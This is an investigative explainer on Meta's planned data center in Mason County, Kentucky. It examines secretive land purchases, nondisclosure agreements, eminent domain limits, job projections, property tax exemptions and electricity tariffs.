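Tim Grosser and his son Andy have given the fullest account of the offers. The first, in November 2024, was $15,000 an acre, or $3.75 million for their 250 acres. They refused, and by March 2025 the offer had risen to $35,000 an acre, or $8.75 million. Kainz puts the March offer at $10 million, and LEX 18's *Mason County family offered almost $8M for farm* puts it at slightly less than $8 million, so the reports differ on the rate or the acreage. Later, "they said, 'You can name your price,'" Tim Grosser told LPM News, a public radio newsroom in Louisville.

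Offers tend to rise like this when a buyer still needs a parcel to complete its site. The Grossers had little idea how large the site would be. According to Tim Grosser's account in the Ledger Independent, McNeill spoke of buying his farm and three or four others. Grosser correctly suspected that the buyer wanted the whole area. An owner who thinks the buyer wants only four farms has much less reason to ask for a high price than one who knows it wants twenty.

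The Grossers also had little time to decide. Andy Grosser told LEX 18 that the buyer's side wanted an answer within about five days, which is hardly enough time to find a lawyer and get an appraisal.

To learn more, they would have had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to Kainz, it offered limited information about the project's purpose, size and timeline, and would have barred Tim Grosser from discussing the details with third parties. He could not have compared offers with his neighbours, and because the agreement did not name the company, he still would not have known who was buying the farms.

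By October 2025, McHugh had confirmed that the developers could easily build around Grosser's land, so if Grosser had been holding out for money, he had probably waited too long.

### What the sellers knew

Delsia Bare's family told Kainz that they had signed a contract with the industrial development authority at $60,000 an acre before learning from neighbours that the buyer planned a data center. They then asked McHugh to release them from the contract and its confidentiality clause, and he or the authority apparently agreed. That price is also the rate for Ida Huddleston's 71 acres, so she may have signed too.

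It is hard to call this an informed bargain. The family was keeping more than half its land, next to the site, and could not work out what they would lose by selling without knowing what the company would build. Buyers do not usually have to explain their plans, and someone who sells a house and moves away may not care what they are.

The confidentiality clauses also made it harder for owners to compare prices. Offers in the county ranged from $15,000 to $60,000 an acre within about six months. An owner who signed at the lowest price would get a quarter of Huddleston's rate, perhaps for very similar land, though it is unclear whether anyone did. One remedy is a clause requiring the company to pay every seller the highest price it pays any of them. Early sellers would lose nothing by trusting the company, and it could credibly refuse to raise its offer to a holdout because it would have to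 pay all the other sellers more too.

Tenants had even less information. WVXU's *Data center near Maysville sparks debate about land use* (2026) describes a mobile-home resident who says the $50,000 her landlord is giving her to relocate will not cover the move. WVXU also reports that landowners signed confidentiality agreements. If her landlord signed one, she may have had to judge that sum without knowing the price of the land under her home.

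Officials sometimes added to the confusion. At the fiscal court meeting on July 15, 2025, Max Moran said he had heard of offers as high as $60,000 an acre. John Estill, the county attorney, replied that the county government was not out offering that "kind of money", the Ledger Independent reported. His reply may have been literally true, since the development authority is a separate body and the company presumably supplied the money. But a local public authority was the other party to the Huddleston contract, at $60,000 an acre. Residents could easily have concluded from Estill's reply that no public body was involved.

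Using officials as go-betweens also changes the negotiation. A farmer can hang up on a land broker, but when the head of the county government calls, she may wonder whether he can take the farm, or whether refusing will count against her the next time she needs something from the county. There is no good evidence that McNeill hinted at either, but a call from a private broker would not have raised these concerns.

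### The officials' agreements

McNeill and two of the three commissioners had signed non-disclosure agreements about the data center, and McNeill said at the July meeting that he was under 12 to 14 such agreements for various projects. Estill and McHugh also signed agreements about the data center. These agreements are common in the industry. Kainz cites a study that found them in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centers.

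Kentucky law allows for this secrecy. Under the open-meetings law, officials may meet a business privately about a specific proposal if open discussion would "jeopardize the siting, retention, expansion, or upgrading of the business". The open-records law exempts documents about a possible business location unless the company's interest in it has already been publicly disclosed. Jennifer Setty-Botkin, who lives across the road from one of the sellers, asked for the project's impact studies and contracts, and NBC News made its own request. Both lost on appeal. This exemption may let a company keep the records closed for longer by staying anonymous.

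These exceptions let officials keep quiet, but an official who signs an agreement promising the company her silence can no longer decide to speak when voters object.

Estill defended signing by saying that businesses "will not talk to you" otherwise, and that it was the only way for elected officials to stay informed. McHugh told LPM News that he could have pursued the project without telling the city or county commissioners. Estill also argued that the secrecy was temporary, because any project would eventually need a zoning change and there would be public meetings.

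Estill was probably right that Meta would have refused to talk. Louisiana's economic development secretary told Type Investigations (2026) that everyone in the negotiations over Meta's Hyperion site had to sign the company's own agreement first. In *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback*, Hunterbrook Media used corporate filings to trace two anonymous data center developers to Meta and found that their agreements with local officials were almost identical.

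Other companies are more flexible about secrecy. West Feliciana Parish in Louisiana is getting a $10 billion data center, the same price as the first phase in Mason County, and the parish president, Kenny Havard, chose not to use non-disclosure agreements. The parish put the land, water and power agreements online, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*. Residents still worry about water and noise.

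Estill's second argument did not hold up. At the public hearings, the company's lawyer refused to name it, and the county approved the rezoning in May 2026 while the company was still publicly unnamed. The holdout problem does not explain this secrecy very well. Eighteen owners had signed by October 2025, and a price in a signed contract does not rise when the buyer's name comes out. Yet Meta stayed anonymous for another year. It may still have wanted more land, since Swartsell describes a company looking to buy 2,900 acres, or it may have wanted to avoid an argument about Meta in particular.

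Pat Garofalo, of the think tank American Economic Liberties Project, objects that secrecy weakens the county's bargaining position. He told Niemeyer that it prevents rival companies from offering better terms, such as lower water use or a larger share of the electricity costs. Communities competing for the same project also cannot see what the others have offered. McNeill saw no merit in this argument because he thought no competitor would bring more jobs or suit the local schools better.

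McNeill may be right, but rivals could not bid for a site they didn't know was available. Even so, Garofalo's open auction might have attracted nobody, since few companies build campuses this large. A more certain benefit of openness is that people can compare terms. Officials who knew the company's name could look up what Meta had promised other towns and ask for the same. Residents who didn't know the name could not do this or check whether their officials had.

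### Could anyone have taken the farm?

Tim Grosser told the Ledger Independent in 2025 that people had used the term eminent domain to "threaten" owners into selling. Describing someone else's experience, he alleged that "two people from the power plant" had threatened one owner, who then gave in and signed. The article quotes a spokesman for East Kentucky Power, which owns the plant, on electricity rates but not on this allegation.

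At the July meeting, McNeill said he did not intend to use eminent domain. Estill said the county had used it only about twice in 30 or 40 years, for a courthouse and perhaps a landfill expansion, and did not want to sue its own citizens. But he would not rule it out in advance as a matter of policy.

The law should have reassured her more than it did. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the US Supreme Court allowed a Connecticut city to take homes for private redevelopment because it counted economic development as a public use. Forty-five states passed reforms in response, according to *Power companies are using eminent domain to seize land for data centers* (Walayat, 2026). The reform that the Kentucky General Assembly passed in 2006 covers her situation almost exactly.

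The statute, KRS 416.675, allows condemnation only for a "public use", which includes government ownership or occupation, the clearance of blighted areas and the operation of public utilities (FindLaw, *Public use required; no condemnation for indirect benefit; exemption*). It prohibits taking private property to transfer it to a private owner for economic development that benefits the public "only indirectly", such as through tax revenue or employment. Officials justified the data center largely by the jobs and tax revenue it would bring, so the county could not lawfully have condemned Bare's 463 acres and transferred them to Meta.

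A county probably could not condemn the land, keep the title and lease it to the company. Government ownership counts as a public use, but the statute lets private tenants occupy only an "incidental area" within a public project, and a data center campus would take up the whole site. Kentucky also has a separate condemnation power for industrial buildings, but Justia's *Definition of "building" and "industrial building"* shows that it applies to blighted areas, and a working farm would probably not qualify as blighted.

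The Kentucky Resources Council explains that even a privately owned electric utility can condemn land for transmission lines in Kentucky, because the legislature treats them as a public use. Kainz reports that the data center would need new lines to carry power from the Spurlock station. If one had to cross the family's farm, East Kentucky Power could probably force the family to accept an easement, which would let the utility build and maintain the line on a strip of land the family still owned. A strip 150 feet wide would take up about 18 acres per mile.

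The family would lose the view and some use of that strip, but they would keep the farm. A house in the path would be a much more serious problem. *‘My childhood home is being taken’* (Hong, 2026) reports that nearly 30 homeowners in Georgia are in the way of one proposed line, as the state's main utility expands its grid for data centers.

The family could argue in court that a line for one private customer is not a public use. Walayat's examples suggest that they would have a chance only if the line benefited no one else in Kentucky. Mississippi's supreme court blocked a line in 1984 because it would have served no customers in the state, but courts in South Dakota and Vermont sided with utilities whose lines brought at least some power or reliability to local customers. East Kentucky Power would surely say that its line strengthened the local grid.

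If the family lost, they would get compensation. DBL Law's *Kentucky Eminent Domain* explains that this is generally the market value of the whole property before the taking minus the value of what remains. Owners can also argue for a value based on the most profitable use for which the land is reasonably suitable. Because land next door is selling for data center use, the family could ask for much more than $6,000 an acre, though the utility would reply that the family's fields are still zoned for farming.

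The utility's right to condemn land for power lines may explain the threat that Grosser described. Someone from the power plant could have truthfully mentioned this right, and the owner could have thought she was about to lose her farm. If the visitors did threaten to take the farm for the data center, they were wrong about the law, but the threat could still work on an owner who had not seen a lawyer.

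Gioino reported that Bare feared eminent domain. McNeill could have calmed owners like Bare by saying that the county had no power to take a farm for a private data center. He could easily have put that in writing to all twenty owners before any of them signed.

### Attempts to limit the secrecy

Kentucky legislators tried to restrict these agreements in 2026. Senator Keturah Herron introduced a bill on March 2 that would have stopped public agencies from promising data center developers more confidentiality than state law already allows. The bill, the Kentucky General Assembly's *AN ACT relating to data centers* (2026), would also have made public the owner's or operator's name, the tax benefits and the expected power and water use, but only after an agency had approved the project or signed an agreement.

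The bill would not have changed much in Mason County. It left the existing exceptions for business prospects in place. If it had been in force, the rezoning vote in May would probably have triggered disclosure, so residents would have learned Meta's name about five months sooner, but still after the vote. The bill might have helped sellers a little more, because the Huddleston contract was with a public authority and its confidentiality clause might have fallen under the ban.

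As of March 10, the Kentucky General Assembly's *Senate Bill 330* (2026) page showed the bill still in the committee that assigns bills to other committees. The legislature ended its session in mid-April without passing any limits on data centers, Glasgow News 1 reported. Representative Adam Moore plans another bill for 2027. LINK nky (2026) reports that it would allow hyperscale data centers only in places that had held public hearings, adopted a siting ordinance and approved the project through their governing body or a ballot.

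Most other states have done no better. Legislators in more than a dozen states introduced bills against such agreements, but by late August only Delaware's legislature had passed a data center transparency measure, according to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026). That month, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, acted on his own authority to bar the state agencies he controls from signing non-disclosure agreements with data center developers (*States are starting to ban the secrecy behind AI data centers*, Tom's Guide).

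Pima County, Arizona, has a more useful rule for a place like Maysville. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* explains that all nondisclosure agreements for these projects there expire 90 days before a county body votes on the project. Under that rule, Mason County residents would have known about Meta by February 21, 2026, in time for the March hearings, but the owners who signed in 2025 still would not have known who the buyer was.

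Microsoft announced in March 2026 that it would stop using non-disclosure agreements with local governments. At an Ohio legislative hearing a few months later, Meta, Google and Amazon declined to make the same promise, according to Bisnow. Microsoft will keep using the agreements when it buys land from private owners, Quartz reports, so a farmer in Tim Grosser's position could still have to sign one to learn anything.

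## Jobs and tax revenue

Ida Huddleston called the promised growth "a scam" about seven months before Meta's deal with the county became public. The deal's terms and Meta's record elsewhere now give a better basis for judging her claim. The county will probably get its 400 permanent jobs if Meta builds all six data centers, but the first one is likely to employ between 70 and 200 people. Mason County and its schools will collect far more from the site than they would from farmland, though far less than they would under ordinary property tax.

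### Are 400 permanent jobs realistic?

The job projections have grown. In 2025, WCPO's *Potential for $1 billion data center sparks debate in rural Mason County* reported projections of 1,000 construction jobs and 400 permanent ones with six-figure salaries, while WEKU (2025) reported "up to 400 jobs" averaging $80,000. By October 2026, officials were projecting 2,000 construction jobs and "at least 400" permanent ones, according to EconoTimes. The 400 figure had changed from a maximum to a minimum, but the planned investment had also grown about tenfold.

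Announcements about Meta's other sites show roughly how many people it employs for a given amount of floor space or power. The Missouri Governor's Office's *Governor Parson Announces Meta Selects Kansas City* (2022) listed up to 100 jobs for nearly a million square feet. Louisiana Economic Development, the state's business recruitment agency, announced 500 or more jobs for the original four-million-square-foot plan at Hyperion. Meta's one-gigawatt campus in Lebanon, Indiana, is expected to have 300. The *Kentucky Statewide Data Center Report* (2026) from NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, estimates about 200 jobs for a 400-megawatt campus in Kentucky.

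The table applies each ratio to Mason County, using 718,740 square feet and 396 megawatts for each building.

| Comparison | Jobs | Size | Implied jobs, first building | Implied jobs, all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas City | 100 | 1 million sq ft | 70 | 430 |
| Hyperion, original plan | 500 | 4 million sq ft | 90 | 540 |
| Lebanon | 300 | 1,000 MW | 120 | 710 |
| NetChoice's model | 200 | 400 MW | 200 | 1,190 |

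By any of these ratios, 400 jobs is too high for the first building and somewhat low for all six. McHugh was describing a campus of several buildings when he first used the number, so he probably meant the whole campus. But the later buildings may not open until the late 2030s, if Meta builds them at all. A resident who heard "400 jobs" in 2025 could easily have expected those jobs within a few years.

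These ratios come from forecasts, which companies and governors have reasons to make generous. Headcounts at finished sites, such as the Meta data center in Gallatin, Tennessee, would be better evidence.

Sean O'Leary, a researcher at the Ohio River Valley Institute, a think tank, told the Ledger Independent that data centers typically average 20 to 60 employees each. His figure comes from about half a dozen companies that only build and run data centers. Many of these companies rent space to tenants, whose own technicians may maintain the servers without appearing on the landlord's payroll. Meta will run its own servers, and McHugh's list of jobs also includes project managers, security guards and restaurant staff. O'Leary's average covers hundreds of sites around the world, many presumably much smaller than a 396-megawatt building.

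O'Leary's figure is closer to the county's than it looks, because 400 jobs spread over six buildings is about 67 per building, just above the top of his range. Delsia Bare's guess of no more than 50 permanent jobs is probably too low even for the first building, though it may be closer than 400 to the actual number there.

### Does Meta have to create them?

The 400 jobs appear to be a forecast that Meta can miss without penalty. In the terms Bailey describes, Meta's payments depend on the floor area of its buildings and its electricity bill, and the property tax exemption does not require it to hire anyone. The agreements could still contain a hiring target, but officials would have had good reason to publicize one.

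The state tax break for data centers seems to work the same way. Under House Bill 775, the 2025 law behind it, a company in a county of up to 50,000 people must invest at least $25 million within five years of preliminary approval. Meta's investment in its first phase would be 400 times that minimum. The Kentucky Legislature's *Memorandum of agreement*, the section of state law on contracts with these companies, requires them to give the state documents showing they have met the minimum. The state may negotiate other terms, so it could ask for jobs too.

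In Louisiana, Meta must have the equivalent of 300 full-time jobs by 2030, 450 by 2032 and 500 by the end of 2034 to keep the highest property tax exemption at Hyperion, according to *Louisiana Hands Meta a Tax Break and Power* (2025). The article also cites a finding by Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, that nearly half of state tax subsidies for data centers require no new jobs. A similar clause in Mason County would have cost Meta nothing if the projection was right, and residents would have learned from it which buildings the 400 jobs were supposed to be in.

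### The construction jobs

The 2,000 construction jobs are easier to believe. NetChoice estimates 2,800 to 3,400 a year over two years for a campus the size of Meta's first phase, so the county's number is low by the industry's standards. But a county of 17,000 people can't supply that many builders, so many of them will commute or live there temporarily.

Two years of construction work for 2,000 people is 4,000 job-years. A data center with 100 permanent employees would take 40 years to provide as much. If Meta stops after one building, construction could account for about half of the on-site work the project ever creates.

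O'Leary also warned that headline investment figures are a poor guide to what a local economy receives, because most of the equipment comes from elsewhere. Bailey assumes that equipment makes up 80% of the $10 billion, which would leave about $2 billion for everything else. Meta has so far awarded $1.6 billion in contracts to Louisiana businesses, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. That is about 3% of the project's planned cost, and firms anywhere in the state can share it.

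O'Leary's own comparison is less persuasive. He pointed to eight eastern Ohio counties where population and jobs fell by about 10% while the gas industry invested $110 billion, but those counties might have shrunk even faster without the gas. Owen McNeill hopes the data center will reverse Mason County's decline, and O'Leary's example does show that enormous investment can fail to reverse a similar one.

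### The three agreements

In October, the fiscal court approved three agreements that Meta needed before it could establish the campus, according to *Meta is behind Mason County data center project* (Tate, 2026). The agreements cover Meta's contribution to local infrastructure, a 40-year industrial revenue bond, and yearly payments in place of property tax.

The infrastructure contribution is $130 million for water, wastewater, roads and public safety, according to *Data center plans demand public scrutiny* (2026), an opinion column in WinCity Voices, from Winchester, Kentucky. That is about $7,600 per resident, and more than double the $55 million for water and roads that the company's lawyer mentioned in March. Some of it will pay for things the data center needs.

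The bond exists mainly to change who owns the property on paper. These arrangements usually work as follows:

1. The county issues a bond to finance the project. The company or an affiliate often buys the bond itself, so the county is not borrowing from the public or spending its own money.
2. The county uses the proceeds to "buy" the buildings and equipment, and becomes their legal owner.
3. The county leases everything back to the company. The rent covers the payments on the bond, so most of the money travels in a circle.
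4. Kentucky's constitution exempts government property from property tax, so the company owes the county and the schools no property tax on the land, buildings or servers.
5. When the bond ends, the company normally takes back ownership and the property becomes taxable again.

Meta controls the data center throughout, and Mason County cannot in practice sell or occupy it. The county is also probably not risking much of its own money, because such bonds are normally repaid only from the company's rent.

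A new 40-year property tax exemption starts with each later building, so Meta could pay no property tax on the last one until 2078 if it opened in 2038.

### What the deal costs, compared with ordinary tax

Meta will make payments in lieu of taxes, or PILOTs, of $7.94 per square foot to the county and $3.18 per square foot to the school district. Bailey estimates that without this arrangement, Meta would owe the county and its schools about $59 million a year once the first data center is finished and equipped.

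| First data center | Per year |
|---|---|
| Ordinary county and school property tax | $59 million |
| PILOT to the county | $5 million |
| PILOT to the schools | $2 million |
| Property tax forgone | $52 million |

Bailey rounds the last figure to $50 million. His PILOT totals imply a building of about 630,000 square feet. Using Baxtel's figure of 718,740 square feet, the payments would be $5.7 million and $2.3 million, or $8 million in total. With either size, Meta would pay about an eighth of the ordinary tax bill.

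If the first building employed 400 people, the forgone tax would be $125,000 a year per job, well above the $80,000 average salary. With 100 employees, it would be $500,000 per job. That would be a very expensive way to create jobs, provided that Meta would have come and paid the full tax without the tax break.

Kentucky school districts can tax utility bills at up to 3%, and the agreement separately guarantees Mason County's schools at least $10 million a year from the tax on Meta's electricity. The minimum rises by $2.5 million with each additional building.

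Meta would probably have owed most of that $10 million anyway, so it doesn't make up for much of the lost property tax. At a 3% rate, Meta would have to buy $333 million of electricity to owe $10 million in tax. A 396-megawatt site running at full capacity all year uses about 3.5 million megawatt-hours, so Meta would have to pay around 9.6 cents per kilowatt-hour to owe that much. Large industrial customers in Kentucky usually pay less. At 6.5 cents, the tax alone would raise about $6.8 million, and the guarantee would add the other $3.2 million.

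The schools receive an oddly small share of the PILOTs, 29%, compared with 56% of local tax revenue in NetChoice's model of a data center in eastern Kentucky. The fiscal court approved a deal that gives its own budget the larger payment. But if the utility tax is included, the schools receive $12 million of a combined $17 million.

The payments would also lose value unless the rates per square foot rise with prices. At 2.5% annual inflation, a $7 million payment made 40 years from now would be worth about $2.6 million in today's money. Ordinary property tax revenue would lose less value, because Meta would keep replacing old servers with new ones at then-current prices.

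Chuck Witt, who wrote the WinCity Voices column, asks whether Meta might abandon the site when the 40 years are up and leave the county to clean it up. If Meta is still using the data center, the county could then tax all the equipment in it. If Meta has left, most of the taxable value will be gone, and the county will have a very large building designed for one purpose. A requirement to set aside money for demolition would deal with this risk cheaply.

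### How reliable is the $59 million?

Bailey works for a group that opposes the deal, and his estimate depends on how quickly the equipment loses value for tax purposes. NetChoice, which has the opposite bias, estimates $369 million in local tax revenue over two years of construction and ten of operation. Spread over the ten operating years, that is roughly $37 million a year, well below Bailey's figure for property tax alone. NetChoice may be assuming cheaper equipment or different tax rates.

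But Mason County's deal looks poor even by the trade group's numbers. Over ten years of operation, the PILOTs and the minimum utility tax would bring in about $170 million, less than half of NetChoice's total. If that total includes utility tax, the county and its schools are giving up around $20 million a year instead of $50 million.

State aid also probably makes the schools' net loss smaller than the gross figure. Kentucky gives less aid to districts with more taxable property, so taxing Meta's property in full would have reduced the local schools' aid. The exemption keeps billions of dollars' worth of that property off the tax rolls and may protect the aid.

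### Compared with what?

Farmland produces very little tax. If all 2,900 acres were worth the local price of $6,000 an acre and the combined local tax rate was 1%, the land would bring in $174,000 a year. Both assumptions are probably generous, since Kentucky taxes farmland on its value for farming. The PILOTs alone would bring in about 40 times as much.

So the county gains around $7 million a year compared with taxing the land as farmland, and loses around $50 million a year compared with charging Meta the ordinary tax bill. The first comparison is right if Meta would have gone elsewhere without the exemption, and the second is right if it would have come anyway.

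Nobody in Mason County can be certain whether Meta would have come if it had to pay full property tax. With the deal, the county and schools get at least $17 million a year, counting the utility tax. They would have received about $69 million if they had insisted on full property tax and Meta had still come. Insisting would have brought in more money on average if there was more than about a 25% chance that Meta would accept, since a quarter of $69 million is roughly $17 million. Jobs and infrastructure raise that threshold somewhat, because the county would lose those too if Meta left.

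Estimates of how often incentives change where a company locates vary widely. Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, reviewed the research in 2018 and concluded that typical incentives change between 2% and 25% of these decisions. The other 75% or more of companies would have made a similar choice without the incentive. If Meta is like those companies, Mason County gave away a lot of money for a project it would have gotten anyway.

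Tax breaks may influence data centers more than other businesses. Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated in 2019 that 90% of the data center investment that received the state's sales tax exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. A data center doesn't need to be near customers or a particular workforce the way many businesses do, and its equipment is so expensive that taxes can matter a lot. If there was only a 10% chance that Meta would come at the full rate, Mason County would have been right to make the deal.

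The Virginia estimate is more relevant to this industry, but it concerns a different tax and partly reflects similar breaks offered by other states. An exemption can be worthwhile for each state acting alone but cost the states money collectively, because companies would still have to build somewhere if no state offered one.

### What the county would need to know about Meta

McNeill's defence is that the county had to compete with hundreds of other sites and would get new infrastructure in return. East Kentucky Power's spokesman, Nick Comer, told Snyder that the project offered a tax base to support schools, roads and medical services. When Comer spoke in May, the county had not yet approved the exemption that would remove most of that tax base.

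McNeill is right that Meta gets tax breaks elsewhere. Indiana committed to a 35-year sales tax exemption for the Lebanon campus, News From The States reported. In the Indiana Economic Development Corporation's announcement (2026), Lebanon's mayor praised the project for providing a long-term tax base while keeping residents' taxes low.

But we can infer little about Meta's options at the end from the number of sites it considered at the beginning. To judge the deal, the county would need to know whether another site could supply as much power as soon, how far Meta had got in buying land there, and what share of ordinary property tax it would have paid. Mason County could probably have asked for much more if the runner-up was a year behind. If two sites were equally ready, a tax difference of $50 million a year might well have decided where Meta built.

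That difference is large for the county but modest for Meta. At a 7% discount rate, $50 million a year for 40 years is worth about $670 million today, or 6.7% of the cost of the first phase. The share is smaller if the cost includes the servers Meta will buy later. A company might switch between similar sites to save that much, but it would be less likely to give up a good power supply for the same saving.

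The county also weakened its position by approving the rezoning in May, before it approved the tax agreements in October. Snyder reported in May that the company still had the final say on whether to build, so Meta had its zoning and could still decide not to build while the fiscal court was considering the tax terms. The two sides may have privately settled those terms earlier, but in that case residents at the rezoning hearings were arguing about a project without knowing what it would pay.

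The county could also have asked for more than an eighth of the ordinary property tax without demanding all of it. It could have sought half, about $30 million a year, or payments that grew with the value of the equipment. Meta might have refused, but it seems unlikely that $7 million was the most it would pay for a site it had spent two years assembling. This is the strongest reason to think the county made a poor bargain, even if it was right to offer Meta some discount.

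Such deals are harder to judge when the recipients are secret. Only 11 states disclose which companies receive data center tax breaks, according to Fortune (2026). The magazine cites a Good Jobs First estimate that an Amazon facility in New Carlisle, Indiana, received a 50-year local abatement worth $4 billion, or $80 million a year. Mason County's exemption would be large but not unique, at about $2 billion over 40 years for the first building alone.

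Huddleston's word "scam" is too strong, because the data center will employ people and pay more than the $1 million or $2 million a year in taxes that O'Leary predicted. But her suspicion was reasonable. Before the deal, News From The States reported that officials were promoting a boost in property tax bigger than the contributions of many of the county's top taxpayers combined. Residents who heard that had no reason to expect that Meta would pay no local property tax.

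### The state's decision

Meta could also receive an exemption from Kentucky's 6% sales tax. If it spends $8 billion on equipment for the first data center, the exemption would save it $480 million. Bailey expects Meta to replace the equipment every three to five years for the next 50 years, and it would save more each time. If Meta spent $8 billion every five years, it would save $4.8 billion over the 50 years.

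The sales tax exemption would reduce the state's revenue. NetChoice estimates that its model campus would generate $227 million to $232 million in state tax revenue over 12 years, less than half of what the exemption could cost on the first set of equipment. Kentucky would still gain revenue if Meta would not have built there without the exemption, because the state can't collect sales tax on servers installed in Indiana.

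Meta's taxes may fall further if its lawyers persuade Kentucky to treat data centers as manufacturing facilities. Meta would then save about $12 million a year in state tax on its equipment, and its sales tax on electricity would probably fall by half. Bailey estimates that this would bring the yearly tax breaks on the first building to roughly $70 million, not counting the exemption on equipment purchases.

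In August 2026, seven weeks before McNeill named Meta, Governor Andy Beshear called for an end to the state incentives (Sonka, 2026, *Kentucky Gov. Andy Beshear calls for ending state tax incentives*). Republican lawmakers, who passed the incentives, are also having doubts and could reverse them in 2027 (James, 2026, *Tax incentives for data centers locating in Kentucky could be reversed*).

Beshear's promise in October to look closely at the incentives matters because the sales tax exemption needs approval from the Kentucky Economic Development Finance Authority, a state board that meets monthly. The board does not appear to have announced a decision on Meta by early December. Meta has good reason to seek approval before the legislature returns, and the state can ask for the hiring commitment that the county seems not to have obtained.

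## Electricity, water and farmland

Ida Huddleston and Delsia Bare also objected to the data center because they feared it would harm the county's water and soil and the country's food supply. Neighbours such as Tim Grosser worried about electricity bills, noise and wildlife. Higher bills could affect the most people, since any increase would reach far beyond Mason County. Earthmoving is probably a bigger threat to nearby wells than the cooling system.

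### How much electricity

In March 2026, WCPO still described the project as 2.2 gigawatts, the amount of power the unnamed customer had requested ten months earlier. The first building would need 396 megawatts, or 18% of that.

*Data Centers in Kentucky* (2026), a report for state legislators by the Kentucky Energy Planning and Inventory Commission, equates 100 megawatts of continuous demand with the average electricity use of about 80,000 homes. Data centers rarely draw their maximum power all year, so the table applies that ratio to three levels of average load.

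| Average load | First building (396 MW) | Full request (2,200 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.1 million MWh, 190,000 homes | 11.6 million MWh, 1.1 million homes |
| 80% | 2.8 million MWh, 250,000 homes | 15.4 million MWh, 1.4 million homes |
| 100% | 3.5 million MWh, 320,000 homes | 19.3 million MWh, 1.8 million homes |

If the first building runs at 80% of capacity, which is a reasonable guess, it would use about as much electricity as 35 times the number of homes in Mason County.

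Grosser told the Ledger Independent that the power company would have to double its output for the project. East Kentucky Power's plants can produce roughly 3 gigawatts, so the project's 2.2 gigawatts would add about 70% to the capacity it needs. But the cooperative built those plants to meet demand on the coldest winter mornings, and its average demand is around half as high. A data center runs day and night, so the full campus would probably double the electricity the cooperative sells. The first building alone would add about a fifth.

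Tate reported in *Would data centers lower rates* (2026) that the cooperative plans to build gas plants of 745 megawatts in Pulaski County and 214 megawatts in Casey County. Together the plants could supply the first building twice over but would meet less than half of the full request, and existing customers will need some of their output. Executives testified in March 2026 that the cooperative had no contract to power any data center.

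Mason County's project is also competing with others for power. By June, East Kentucky Power had 11 active data center proposals seeking more than 10 gigawatts, according to the energy commission. Kentucky's utilities together generated at most 18.4 gigawatts in the summer of 2024. Developers often explore several places at once, so many of these proposals will probably never be built. The cooperative has to work out which ones are real before it spends billions of dollars on power plants.

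### Who pays for the power

Kentucky utilities must serve any customer in their territory who meets their terms, so East Kentucky Power cannot turn Meta away if it meets them. But the utility can set the terms, and in April 2025 it asked the state's Public Service Commission to approve a special tariff for data centers. The commission approved it with changes that October, in *Electronic Tariff Filing of East Kentucky Power Cooperative, Inc* (2025).

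The tariff covers data centers that need at least 15 megawatts and use, on average, at least 60% of their peak. For a site as large as Meta's, it works as follows:

1. Meta applies for service and pays for studies of what the grid would need.
2. Meta and the cooperative agree on a power supply. Above 250 megawatts, this must include a dedicated source, such as a new power plant.
3. Meta, East Kentucky Power and the local retail cooperative negotiate a contract, which the Public Service Commission must approve.
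4. Meta pays up front for the plants and lines it needs, and pays its estimated operating costs months in advance.
5. Service begins only when the agreed power supply is available.

East Kentucky Power wanted to cap the application fee at $250,000, even though it estimated that handling an application would cost about $268,000. It planned to recover any excess through its general rates. The regulator removed the cap and told the utility to charge each data center the full cost.

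It also raised the deposit from two months of maximum bills to six. At 6.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would take the deposit for Meta's first building from about $38 million to $113 million. Each contract must also come with an assessment of whether the collateral would cover the remaining costs if the customer left, and what rights the cooperative would have if the customer went bankrupt.

Three Kentucky legal and environmental groups wanted the tariff itself to include more of the protections. They asked for contracts of at least 15 years, five years' notice before leaving, and a minimum monthly payment based on 90% of the power a data center had reserved. They argued that a cooperative negotiating each contract separately would be at a disadvantage against a multinational company. The regulator left these terms to the individual contracts.

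This choice is reasonable if the regulator examines each contract closely, because a 20-megawatt data center and a 2-gigawatt campus create very different risks. But residents cannot tell from the tariff alone how well they are protected. Someone in Maysville who wants to know whether Meta could leave after five years would have to read Meta's contract.

### How other customers could still pay more

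If East Kentucky Power builds a power plant for Meta and Meta leaves, the customers of its 16 member cooperatives would eventually pay for any loss, even if the regulator kept the cost out of their rates at first. Those customers own East Kentucky Power, which has no outside shareholders. The energy commission describes a similar case from 1978, when Louisville Gas and Electric, which did have shareholders, got permission to build a generating unit for demand that never fully appeared. The regulator later refused to let the company charge customers for 25% of the plant, so its shareholders bore the loss.

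At around $2,000 per kilowatt, a gas plant for the first building would cost about $800 million, seven times the deposit, so the requirement to pay for new plants up front protects customers much more than the deposit does. The tariff lets the cooperative depart from its terms for good cause, with the regulator's approval, so residents would need to check that Meta's contract keeps the up-front payment.

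Other costs could reach customers even if Meta stays. East Kentucky Power belongs to PJM, which runs the high-voltage grid in all or parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia. The cooperative acknowledges on its page *Data Centers* that neighbouring utilities may share the cost of some upgrades to that grid. In a separate rate application, it asked the Kentucky Public Service Commission for a way to recover regional transmission costs, according to the commission's *Electronic Application of East Kentucky Power Cooperative, Inc. for a General Adjustment* (2026).

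The cooperative cites this cost sharing as a reason to accept data centers. If Meta built just outside the cooperative's territory, the tariff would not apply, and Kentucky customers could pay part of the transmission costs while another state got the jobs. This could easily happen, because Mason County is just across the river from Ohio, much of which is also in PJM. Turning Meta away would spare customers the risk of an abandoned power plant, but might not spare them regional transmission costs.

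PJM also runs a market in which utilities pay for guaranteed generating capacity. Prices in that market rise when demand grows faster than supply, and in 2025 PJM forecast nearly 30 gigawatts of new demand by 2030. A dedicated plant would help by adding supply along with Meta's demand. The three groups wanted the requirement to start at 100 megawatts instead of 250, but Meta's first building would exceed both thresholds.

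Sean O'Leary, of the Ohio River Valley Institute, raised two other concerns before the regulator approved the tariff. The first was that utilities must maintain reserve plants that may sit idle 90% of the time, and need more of them as demand grows. The tariff addresses this by requiring a data center's power supply to cover its share of the reserves. The second was that a data center could shift its computing to cheaper hours and collect payments for reducing its use at peak times, while paying too little towards the system's fixed costs. A high minimum bill would prevent most of this, but the tariff does not set one.

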